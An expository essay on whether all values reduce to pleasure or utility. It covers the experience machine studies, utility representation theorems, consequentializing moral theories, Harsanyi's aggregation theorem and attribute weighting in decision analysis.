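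In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore quotes Sidgwick as saying that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it. Moore replies that it would be better for a beautiful world to exist than a heap of filth, even if nobody could ever see either. Few philosophers have agreed, and by the time of his *Ethics* (1912) Moore himself thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it included some feeling. But he didn't need this example to answer Sidgwick, because even if everything good includes some feeling, the feeling may not be all that makes it good.

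Organic unities do make pluralism harder to check, because a pluralist who dislikes the total can always credit the difference to the whole.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like. Someone who plugs in floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain, convinced that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick thought most people would still refuse to plug in for life because they want to write the novel, not only to feel as if they were writing it. If they are right, pleasant experience isn't the only thing that is good for them.

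Many philosophers thought this refuted hedonism. But people might refuse because they prefer to keep the life they have, whatever it is like, which psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine being told that they had been living in a machine all along by mistake. They could stay and forget what they had been told, or go back to their real lives. One group of 24 students heard nothing about those lives. A second group of 24 heard that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and a third group of 24 heard that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

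In the prison group, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites the remaining 13 per cent as evidence of status quo bias, but someone could hate prison without having that bias or being a hedonist. The Monaco group is more revealing because half of them stayed in the machine, apparently giving up both reality and a great deal of pleasure. Hedonism doesn't explain their choice any better than a love of reality does.

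Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he asked students to choose what would be best for a stranger called Boris, ignoring Boris's family and everyone else. Boris had unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine.

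Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that someone could choose the machine for Boris and still think reality had some value, because the pleasure might outweigh that value. Rowland therefore changed the story so that the two lives were equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a conference talk, returned to people's own lives and examined what happened if their family and friends had already plugged into their own machines.

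| Study | People asked | Choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave the machine for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave it for an undescribed life | 54% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave it for Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | 79 students | Nozick's original offer | 84% |
| Weijers | 77 students | For Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 45.5% |
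| Rowland | 81 people online | For Boris, with both lives equally happy | 90% |
| Weijers | 140 people online | For oneself, with the machine far more enjoyable | 58% |
| Weijers | 101 people online | The same, after family and friends have plugged in | 32% |

(Rowland gives the number of students in the first Boris study as 82, but no whole number of people out of 82 comes to 54.5 per cent for the machine, whereas 42 out of 77 does.)

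Hedonists can fairly say that the bias is real and that Nozick's original story exaggerates people's attachment to reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends such an explanation and adds aversion to risk. People also misread the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused Nozick's offer in Weijers's study seem to have ignored one of its conditions, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality made this kind of mistake, compared with 39 per cent of the other people who chose it.

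The wording also makes a large difference. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. But the pill doesn't change how people perceive the world, so those who accept it may still care about reality.

Status quo bias doesn't seem to explain everything. Between Nozick's original story and the first Boris story, the share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points. In his 2018 talk, Weijers attributes 16 of these points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. Even then, nearly half the students chose reality for Boris over a life that was supposed to be vastly more enjoyable. Weijers concluded that the result was not strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. That seems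 a little generous to hedonism. Rowland's explanation is that people give pleasure a lot of weight but don't think it is the only good, and the split is roughly what that would predict.

Rowland's own result is lopsided partly because of how he asked the question. He gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, which severely undermines his study, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But he also asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that nobody in his story has to give anything up to choose reality. Someone who was 99 per cent sure that only pleasure mattered would still have a slight reason to choose the real life, in case reality mattered too. So the 90 per cent may show that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

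Weijers's last two results suggest that people stay out of the machine in large part because of other people. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), another talk, he says that Nozick was wrong to think that reality is supremely important. This doesn't help the hedonist much, because a woman who stays outside to be with her husband rather than a more charming simulation of him wants something besides pleasant experience.

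### Rawls on living for one end

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls says that people want a single "dominant end", a term he borrows from Hardie, because it promises a method of choice. Someone with only one final aim could in principle always decide by working out which option served it best. One of his examples is Ignatius of Loyola, who thought that people should care about health, wealth and a long life only so far as these served God's purposes. Rawls admits that such a person need not break any rule of rational choice, but he thinks living this way will probably strike people as mad. He says that the self is "disfigured" when it serves just one of its ends "for the sake of system".

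Rawls treats hedonism as an attempt to make the method work for everyone. Pursuing pleasure above all else seems less fanatical than pursuing power or wealth that way, because people find pleasure in so many different activities. But pleasure can settle choices only if it is a definite, measurable quality of feeling, and Rawls thinks that wanting one such quality above everything else is as unbalanced as wanting power above everything else. He thinks this explains why Sidgwick was reluctant to call pleasantness a particular quality of feeling, although his argument needed it to be one. Even if pleasure is a definite feeling, a person may have no way to choose between a brief, intense pleasure and a long, mild one.

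The charge that hedonism is fanatical seems misdirected, because hedonism may itself tell people not to aim only at happiness, as in Parfit's example of Kate. Mill says that happiness should control all other ends without being the only one. But this does not answer the objection that pleasure is too indefinite to settle choices.

### A modern defence of hedonism

Roger Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) probably has the best answer to that charge. Crisp thinks that enjoyable experiences share a felt quality, somewhat as red things and blue things share the property of being coloured. Enjoyment can be a single property even though we feel it only when enjoying something in particular, just as we see colour only by seeing a particular colour. A hedonist can therefore measure one thing while accepting that enjoying a joke feels different from enjoying a cold drink.

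Chris Heathwood instead holds that a sensation is a pleasure if the person wants it for its own sake while having it. This wouldn't make Mill's claim empty, because the insured father wants his children to eat, and their eating isn't one of his sensations. But a critic may ask why getting what one wants should make life better only when one wants a sensation.

Crisp grants that most people prefer real accomplishments to a life in a machine that feels the same. He suggests that they value accomplishment for its own sake because this attitude was useful to our ancestors, so they would probably feel this way even if accomplishment were good only for the enjoyment it brings. That may be right, but natural selection can also explain why people value pleasure. A hedonist can answer that someone with a burnt hand can feel that the pain is bad without needing a theory. This answer is strong, and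 defenders of survival or knowledge can't easily give a similar one. But it doesn't support the further claim that only pain is bad.

Crisp's hedonism is also a theory of what is good for a person. Ross was asking what makes a whole world better, and one of the things he counted was happiness going to people who deserve it. Crisp's theory leads to value monism only if we add that nothing makes the world better unless it makes somebody's life better. We would have to reject that premise if we think a world where a blackmailer is happy and his victim miserable is worse than one where the reverse is true, with the same total of pleasure and pain.

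## How a ranking becomes a utility function

Someone who doubts that every good thing is a form of pleasure may still say that everything comes down to utility. The word can suggest hedonism because Bentham and Mill explained utility in terms of happiness, but economists and decision theorists now usually use it to mean only a number that shows where an outcome stands in someone's preferences. Anyone who proposes happiness, survival, knowledge or nearly any mixture of them as the criterion can therefore restate the proposal as "maximise this function".

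Two theorems explain why this is so easy. Neither limits what a person may prefer. They only require that her preferences fit together.

### Ranking sure outcomes

Suppose a man is choosing how to spend Sunday. He likes walking best, then reading and gardening equally, and housework least. We can give each option a number by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. Walking gets 4, reading and gardening get 3 each, and housework gets 1. Preferred options get higher numbers and tied options get equal ones, so these numbers form a utility function.

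The method depends on two conditions. If A ≽ B means that he finds A at least as preferable as B, the conditions are:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

He strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. He is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B, if both hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a ranking of finitely many options has a utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive. Some pluralists deny that rankings must be complete. Transitivity is needed because no utility function can represent a cycle. If the man preferred walking to reading, reading to housework and housework to walking, the number for walking would have to be higher than itself.

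People may have cyclic preferences when they compare each pair of options in a different respect. A driver might prefer car B to car A because it is faster, car C to car B because it is safer, and car A to car C because it is more beautiful. Larry Temkin, among others, thinks there may be nothing wrong with this. The usual objection is that a dealer could exploit the driver. If the driver owns A, he will swap it for B, and then B for C. He will then pay, say, $100 to swap C for A, which leaves him with his original car and $100 less.

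John Broome replies instead that how desirable a car is can't depend on which other car someone compares it with, provided each option is fully described. If the comparison changes how the driver sees the car, the description should include that. This may be reasonable for cars, but redescribing the options can make almost any pattern of choice count as consistent.

Counting no longer works if there are infinitely many options, such as every possible quantity of bread and wine. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a complete and transitive ranking of these bundles still has a utility function if it is also continuous. Roughly, a ranking is continuous if it never jumps when the quantities change slightly. More exactly, if a sequence of bundles approaches a bundle x, and every bundle in the sequence is at least as good as y, then x is also at least as good as y. Likewise, if every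 bundle in the sequence is at most as good as y, then so is x.

The proof is simplest for someone who always wants more of both goods. We give each bundle a number by finding a bundle with equal numbers of loaves and bottles that she likes exactly as much. If she is indifferent between one loaf with nine bottles and three loaves with three bottles, the first bundle gets the number 3. Such an equal bundle must exist. An empty bundle is no better than the one we are measuring, and a large enough equal bundle is at least as good, so by continuity some equal bundle in that range is exactly as good.

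These numbers only show an order. The man's options for Sunday could equally well be numbered 1,000, 2, 2 and −7. So it makes no sense to average the numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with two pairs of options. If one pair has utilities 2 and 4 and the other has 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which is higher than the first.

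### Ranking gambles

Most real choices are gambles, so people need to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure this in 1944. They considered preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. In the table, L and N are lotteries, and pL + (1 − p)N is a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

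| Axiom | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two gambles. | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | If M is between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M for some p from 0 to 1 |
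| Independence | Mixing the same third gamble into L and M, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better. | L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, whenever 0 < p ≤ 1 |

Continuity can be plausible even when one of the outcomes is terrible. People cross a busy road to buy a newspaper, so they accept some very small chance of death for a small gain, though nobody would accept certain death for it. Independence seems obvious in simple cases. If a guest prefers tea to coffee, she should also prefer "tea if the coin lands heads, water if tails" to "coffee if heads, water if tails", since she gets water on tails either way.

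In Mark Machina's well-known counterexample, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The independence axiom implies that she should be indifferent to the toss as well, because she is indifferent between its two results. Defenders of the axiom answer that getting a treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism. This is the same kind of reply as Broome's, and it seems reasonable here too.

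If an agent satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

The O's are the possible outcomes of L and the p's are their probabilities. The forum writer Abram Demski describes this as deciding by the average case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the probabilities could be objective chances, as von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be, or the agent's degrees of belief.

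HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* points out that this has the same form as Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century hypothesis but a somewhat different interpretation. Bernoulli assumed that wealth has a certain utility for its owner, and averaged that utility to judge a gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with preferences between gambles and derive utility from them.

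### The same numbers for different reasons

To see how the measurement works, suppose Rosa has three job offers. A is with an orchestra abroad, B is at a local school, and C is in her uncle's insurance firm. She prefers A to B and B to C, and she is indifferent between B for sure and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. The scale is a matter of convention, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. B must have the same utility as the gamble, which gives

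u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

So B is seven tenths of the way up from C to A. If we had assigned 10 to A and −10 to C, B would have been 4, which is also seven tenths of the way up. Any two such scales are related by u′ = au + b, where a is positive, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are.

We can now predict Rosa's other choices. She should give up B for an 80 per cent chance of A, and otherwise C, but not for a 60 per cent chance. A coin toss between B and C is worth 0.35 to her, so she should prefer a 40 per cent chance of A, and otherwise C, to the coin toss.

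Vera has the same three job offers as Rosa and makes the same choices, but Rosa cares only about her own pleasure, while Vera has five final values. The invented scores below show what each woman expects from each job. Both rank gambles by their average total score.

| | A: orchestra | B: school | C: insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa: pleasure | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Vera: pleasure | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Vera: knowledge | 10 | 5 | 1 |
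| Vera: friendship | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Vera: achievement | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Vera: beauty | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Vera: total | 30 | 24 | 10 |

For Rosa, B is 7 units above C on a range of 10. For Vera, it is 14 units above C on a range of 20. Both women therefore have the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0. These show what they prefer but not why, so they don't show that Vera would enjoy the orchestra less than either of the other jobs.

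We could tell Rosa and Vera apart by giving them more choices. If the orchestra offered a version of the job with three more units of pleasure and five fewer of knowledge, Rosa would find it an improvement and Vera wouldn't. This is like Ross's test of holding pleasure fixed while something else changes. So a ranking of many carefully described outcomes can rule out some accounts of what a person values, but it may not show why she values it. Two people might agree that promise-breaking is bad in every possible case, one because God forbids it and the other because it wrongs the person who relied on the promise.

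When someone says that everything reduces to utility, they may mean that numbers can represent a person's ranking, that a single value underlies that ranking, or that people ought to decide by calculating the numbers. Only the claim about representation follows from the theorems, and only for agents who satisfy the axioms.

Vera is a counterexample to the claim about a single value, because she has a utility function and five final values. It would be circular to say that she prefers the school to the insurance firm because it has more utility, since B has the number 0.7 only because of what she prefers. Some economists hold that preferences are just patterns of choice, while most philosophers take them to be judgments that explain choices. On the philosophers' view, Vera's judgment about the jobs explains what she chooses, and the number only represents that judgment.

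The claim about calculation also fails for practical reasons. A forum post, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, gives an example in which penicillin raises the chance that a sister survives from 0.3 to 0.9. If her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, the expected utilities are 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, and the decision is easy. But the post calls this an inefficient way to make real decisions, because plans usually have many steps and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans to compare. People manage by ruling out whole groups of plans at once, such as all those that begin with injuring oneself.

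Calculation can also get in the way, as it would for Parfit's Kate if she aimed only at her own happiness. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, gives the simpler example of getting to sleep, which is harder when people aim directly at it.

### A ranking with no utility function

A utility function can't represent every ranking. Suppose a scholar gives knowledge lexical priority over pleasure. He always prefers more knowledge, however small the difference, and considers pleasure only to break ties. If k is the amount of knowledge in a life and p is the amount of pleasure, then

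(k, p) ≻ (k′, p′) if and only if k > k′, or k = k′ and p > p′

This ranking is complete and transitive, but it isn't continuous. A life with no pleasure ranks above a life with plenty of pleasure if it has more knowledge, no matter how small the difference. When the difference shrinks to zero, the life with no pleasure ranks lower.

If k and p can be any real numbers, no real-valued function represents the scholar's ranking. Suppose some function u did. For every k, he prefers (k, 1) to (k, 0), so u(k, 1) is greater than u(k, 0), and we can choose a fraction between them. If k′ is greater than k, he prefers even (k′, 0) to (k, 1), so the fraction for k′ is greater than the fraction for k. Every possible amount of knowledge would therefore have a different fraction. But Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than fractions, so u can't exist.

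*The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (Varma, 1989) states the general condition that a ranking has a utility function exactly when it has a countable order-dense subset. This is a list of options, possibly endless, such that whenever the agent prefers x to y, some option on the list is no better than x and no worse than y. The scholar's ranking has no such list, because it would need a separate entry for every amount of knowledge, and even an endless list cannot include them all.

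The problem disappears if knowledge comes in whole units. If k must be a whole number and p is always between 0 and 1, then u = k + p/2 represents the scholar's ranking, because pleasure adds at most 1/2 and so can never make up for losing one unit of knowledge. Someone could therefore say that lexical priority is only a matter of choosing the right numbers.

Once there are gambles, a utility function has to do more than match a ranking of outcomes. Suppose the scholar can have one unit of knowledge and no pleasure for sure, or one unit of pleasure with a 99 per cent chance of the same knowledge and a 1 per cent chance of none. If he judges gambles by expected knowledge first, he chooses the sure thing. But the sure thing has a utility of 1. If knowledge with pleasure has a utility of 1.5 and pleasure alone has 0.5, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 1.49. Assigning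 different utilities wouldn't help, because he would refuse the gamble however small the risk became, which violates the continuity axiom. So anyone who gives one value absolute priority may have a clear criterion of importance without having a utility function.

### Restating moral theories

Most moral theories don't seem to be about maximising anything. A rule such as "keep your promises" doesn't require people to produce as many kept promises as they can. But James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that any plausible moral theory can be matched with a maximising theory on which the same acts are right and wrong. Philosophers call constructing this match "consequentializing" the original theory, because consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome.

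Brown quotes Dreier's recipe, which is to count whatever features of an act the theory considers relevant as part of the act's consequences. If a theory forbids promise-breaking, its consequentialist counterpart ranks an outcome as worse if it contains a broken promise. If the theory forbids it absolutely, the counterpart gives lexical priority to avoiding broken promises. Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) defends this project against critics. His later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Consequentializing*, includes the example of a theory on which God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. That theory's counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent obeys the commandments above outcomes in which he breaks one.

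In a harder case, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Many people think he should keep his promise. But if broken promises are simply bad, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking. Abe ranks the outcome in which he breaks his promise below the one in which Bert and Carl break theirs, because he has a special responsibility for his own actions. A bystander may rank the two outcomes the opposite way.

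To capture an absolute rule against lying, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* suggests that each agent could assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But infinity is not a real number, and a 1 per cent risk of telling a lie would have the same expected value as a 90 per cent risk, namely minus infinity, so the agent would have no reason to choose the smaller risk.

Philosophers who consequentialize theories disagree about what doing so achieves. Portmore hopes to avoid the unwelcome implications of utilitarianism while keeping the idea he finds attractive in it, that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome one ought to prefer. Seth Lazar only wants to put his theory in a form that lets him apply decision theory when people don't know all the facts. Dreier thinks that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view in different notation, like a temperature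 given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

If Dreier is right, restating a theory as maximisation can't show that maximising was what mattered in it. Other theories can be used to restate their rivals in the same way. A follower of Kant who thinks that right acts show proper respect for humanity could add that an act shows such respect if and only if it maximises pleasure. He would then agree with Bentham about every act, but nobody would conclude that Bentham was a Kantian. W. D. Ross had a related worry about explanation. He thought that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong, so its badness can't be what makes it wrong.

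### Theories that resist

Brown argues that some moral theories don't even have a counterpart. He defines consequentialism very generously. All it requires is a complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right acts are exactly the ones that lead to the highest-ranked world available. Let Rᵢ(S) be the options that a theory counts as right when person i chooses from the set S. Brown proves that a theory fits his definition exactly when it satisfies three conditions:

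- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(S) = Rⱼ(S). What is right doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(S) is never empty. There is always something right to do.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice in which x is available.

The rule that Abe should keep his own promise violates agent neutrality. A theory with several absolute prohibitions may violate the second condition, because someone might find that everything he can do breaks one of them.

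Dominance is less obvious. Brown's example is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If the third option produces 60 instead of 120, the threshold falls to 80, and both 100 and 80 are right. No single ranking gives both results, because one that put 100 above 80 would make 80 wrong both times, and one that put them level would make 80 right whenever 100 was.

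Dreier replies that theories with moral dilemmas aren't plausible, so it doesn't matter if they have no counterpart. Martin Peterson replies by suggesting a cyclic ranking, in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A. Every option is then worse than some other, so all three are wrong. This reproduces the dilemma, but a cyclic ranking has no utility function, so following the theory would no longer mean maximising a function.

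To accommodate Abe, defenders give each person a separate ranking. Brown objects that the combined ranking would no longer be unique. It would have to compare an outcome as ranked for Abe with an outcome as ranked for Bert, and since nobody ever chooses between those, the comparisons could go either way without affecting what is right. This matters for a single criterion of importance, though it isn't much of an objection to the claim that numbers can represent the theory, because utility functions are never unique. Brown concludes that on such a theory each person ought to maximise something different.

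Brown thinks his result is good news for consequentialism, because a theory that excludes nothing would have no content.

### Combining people's utilities

Even if every person has a utility function, it doesn't follow that there is one for society. John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for one in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. He proved that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

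W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The a's are the weights and b is a constant. If we also assume that society prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one person does and nobody prefers the other, the weights can all be positive.

An example with two people shows why the assumptions lead to a sum. In one outcome Ana has utility 10 and Ben has 0, in another Ben has 10 and Ana has 0, and in a third each has 5. A fair coin toss between the two unequal outcomes gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and the equal outcome, and society must be too. Society also satisfies the axioms, so for society the toss is worth the average of the two unequal outcomes. If society ranks those two as equally good, it must rank the third as equally good too, with no extra credit for equality of utility.

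This looks like a proof of utilitarianism from hardly any moral premises. It also doesn't seem to need a single final value, since Ana might care only about music and Ben only about his garden.

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the numbers need not measure welfare, and John Weymark developed the objection in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen Debate on Utilitarianism* (1991). Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities represent a person's preferences between gambles, but the theorem does not show that someone with twice the utility is twice as well off.

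Suppose we could measure welfare directly, and Ana and Ben are both cautious about risking it, so that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. A utility of 10 then means a welfare of 100, and a utility of 5 means a welfare of 25. Total welfare is 100 in the unequal outcomes and 50 in the equal one. Harsanyi's formula ranks these outcomes equally, but a utilitarian who wants the most welfare would think the unequal ones twice as good. So a society that follows Harsanyi's formula can be willing to give up half its total welfare for equality.

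One could reply that we can't measure welfare directly, and that people's attitudes to risk give meaning to the idea that one benefit is twice as large as another. Broome has defended a view of this kind. It has some force, but a hedonist such as Crisp can't easily accept it, because he thinks enjoyment is a felt quality that comes in amounts regardless of anyone's attitude to risk.

The theorem also can't show that each person counts equally. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten, they represent her preferences just as well, and dividing her weight by ten leaves society's ranking unchanged. To decide whether people count equally, we would need to compare one person's units with another's, and preferences alone don't let us do that. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two people have identical preferences about three holidays, including all gambles between them, but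 the holidays might range from a living hell to a dream come true for one person and only from bad to quite bad for the other.

### What could count against it

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a philosopher who thinks people care only about their own states of mind. He says that a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness of believing he is well. When someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of a lorry's path, which would not make her happy, he answers that she must have attached a feeling of importance to that decision.

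According to the post, this confuses utility, which outcomes have, with expected utility, which actions have. The philosopher began with a claim about which outcomes mothers want, but ended by saying that the mother took the action she ranked highest, which would be true whatever she wanted.

Redescribing the options can have the same effect. A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake will take the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but the small slice when only the medium and small ones are left. This counts against the claim that he is maximising some function of the size of his slice. If we add "without being greedy" to the description of what he gets, a function will fit his choices again. This addition is reasonable because people do care about not being greedy, and we can still use the new description to predict how he will behave at other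 meals. But if we were willing to add a new detail after every choice, we could fit a function to whatever he did.

Brown's extreme example of something everybody maximises is the number of integers. No action can change how many integers there are, so every action, right or wrong, maximises their number. This obviously doesn't make the number of integers the most important thing.

So anyone who claims that agents maximise X should be able to describe, before seeing what the agents choose, a choice that would count against the claim. The claim that Rosa maximises pleasure passes this test, because her giving up three units of pleasure for some extra knowledge would count against it. If no choice could count against the claim, X is not a substantive candidate for what matters most, whether it is called "happiness", "importance" or "utility".

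## Which value weighs most inside a utility function

Vera has a utility function and five final values, so we can ask which of the five matters most to her. Newsome suggested looking for the term with the most utility.

Vera's utility function is the sum of five scores, and the value with the largest score differs from job to job. It is knowledge at the orchestra (10), friendship at the school (8) and pleasure at the insurance firm (5). Achievement doesn't have the largest score in any of the three jobs, but it makes the biggest difference between the orchestra and the school, with a gap of 6.

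The answer also depends on how we divide the terms. Newsome wonders whether the most important thing might be happiness, virtue and practical wisdom added together. But if we can add terms, Vera could combine achievement and beauty as "art", which would score 13 at the orchestra and beat knowledge.

### Totals and margins

The commenter who put sleep first after three days without it raises a problem for Newsome's proposal. Suppose a man has twelve hours a day to divide between sleep and his friends, and his utility is

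u = 12√s + 2f

where s is hours of sleep and f is hours with friends. His best division is nine hours of sleep and three with friends, which gives 36 + 6 = 42. Sleep has much the larger term. But another minute of sleep would add as much as another minute with friends, since otherwise he could do better by moving a minute from one to the other. In general, people who have divided their time as well as they can will find that the last minute of each activity is worth about the same. At the margin, then, nothing is most important to them.

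After three days without sleep, an hour of sleep would add 12 to utility, compared with 2 for an hour with friends. The commenter is right that sleep now comes first. But the sleep term is 0, so someone looking for the largest term would conclude that friendship mattered most.

Newsome could reply that he means the total over an ordinary life. Totals need a starting point, though, and the function doesn't supply one. We could also write it as

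u = (12√s − 36) + (2f + 36)

which gives every day the same utility as before. On the man's best day, sleep now contributes 0 and friendship contributes 42. The original version measured sleep from none at all, and this one measures it from a good night. Only the difference between one amount of sleep and another means anything. We might insist on starting from no sleep at all, but a man who never slept would presumably die and lose his friends too, so we couldn't put the whole loss down to sleep.

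### Weights and ranges

The value with the largest weight in a utility function does not always decide a choice, and its weight depends on the units used. Suppose a woman is choosing between two towns, and her utility is u = 3h + f, where h is health and f is friendship. One town is better by 1 unit of health and the other by 10 units of friendship. Health has three times the weight, but the difference in health adds only 3 to her utility, while the difference in friendship adds 10, so she chooses the town with more friendship. If we measured health in units a tenth of the size, its weight would fall to 0.3 and she would make the same choices.

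Decision analysts usually avoid the problem of units by scoring the worst level of each attribute among the options as 0 and the best as 1. An attribute is any respect in which the options differ. The value of an option a is then

v(a) = k₁v₁(a) + k₂v₂(a) + … + kₙvₙ(a)

where each v is a score from 0 to 1 and the weights, the k's, add up to 1. For the two towns, friendship gets 10/13 of the weight, or about 0.77, and health gets 0.23.

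Now suppose an estate agent mentions a third town, where the air is so bad that it scores 9 units lower on health than the worse of the other two, while its friendship score falls between theirs. Health now ranges over 10 units, worth 30 in utility, so health gets a weight of 0.75 and friendship 0.25. The woman still prefers the same town, but health is now the "most important" attribute because the comparison includes a town she would never live in.

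### Asking about swings

A weight only makes sense for a particular range, so "How important is health to you?" is a poor question for finding one. The standard alternative is swing weighting, in which people judge how important the change from the worst level to the best is. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, used it with 42 students and staff comparing three cars.

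| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $23,100 | $23,000 | $22,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance, out of 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style, out of 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The method goes like this:

1. The buyer imagines a car with the worst level of everything: $23,100, 22 miles per gallon, 5 for performance and 4 for style.
2. She picks the one attribute she would most like to raise to its best level, and gives that swing 100 points.
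3. She picks the attribute she would raise next, and continues until she has ranked them all.
4. She compares each of the other swings with the top one. If raising style from 4 to 7 is worth half as much to her as raising performance from 5 to 8, style gets 50 points.
5. She divides each number by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

A buyer who gave 100 points to performance, 60 to style, 30 to mileage and 10 to price would have weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The Accord would then score 0.95, the Saturn about 0.16 and the Cavalier 0.05. The same buyer could say without contradicting herself that price is the most important thing about a car, because the prices here differ by only $200.

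*Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes another method, in which people adjust one attribute until they are indifferent between two options. If raising performance 60 per cent of the way up its value scale is as good as raising style from its worst level to its best, then style has 0.6 times the weight of performance. In a study of 336 participants, Sun and colleagues found that the weights depended on which attribute people used as the reference point, apparently because people adjusted too little from where they started.

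### Whether stated weights follow the range

The formula requires an attribute's weight to shrink when the attribute's range shrinks. Researchers measure how far people adjust their weights with an index that is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted too little with both of the methods they tested. Monat reports that their index values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

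*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods of weighting attributes. According to Monat, the index of range sensitivity was only 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-offs. Asking about swings therefore makes weights much more sensitive to range, but not fully so.

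Even an index of 0.62 may adjust the weights too little. In Monat's worked example, with cheaper versions of the same cars, a buyer puts 0.7 of the weight on price and 0.1 on each of the other attributes. The prices differ by only $200, so the weight on price should fall to about 0.18, and the Accord then wins easily. With an index of 0.62, the weight on price falls only to 0.51, and the Cavalier wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

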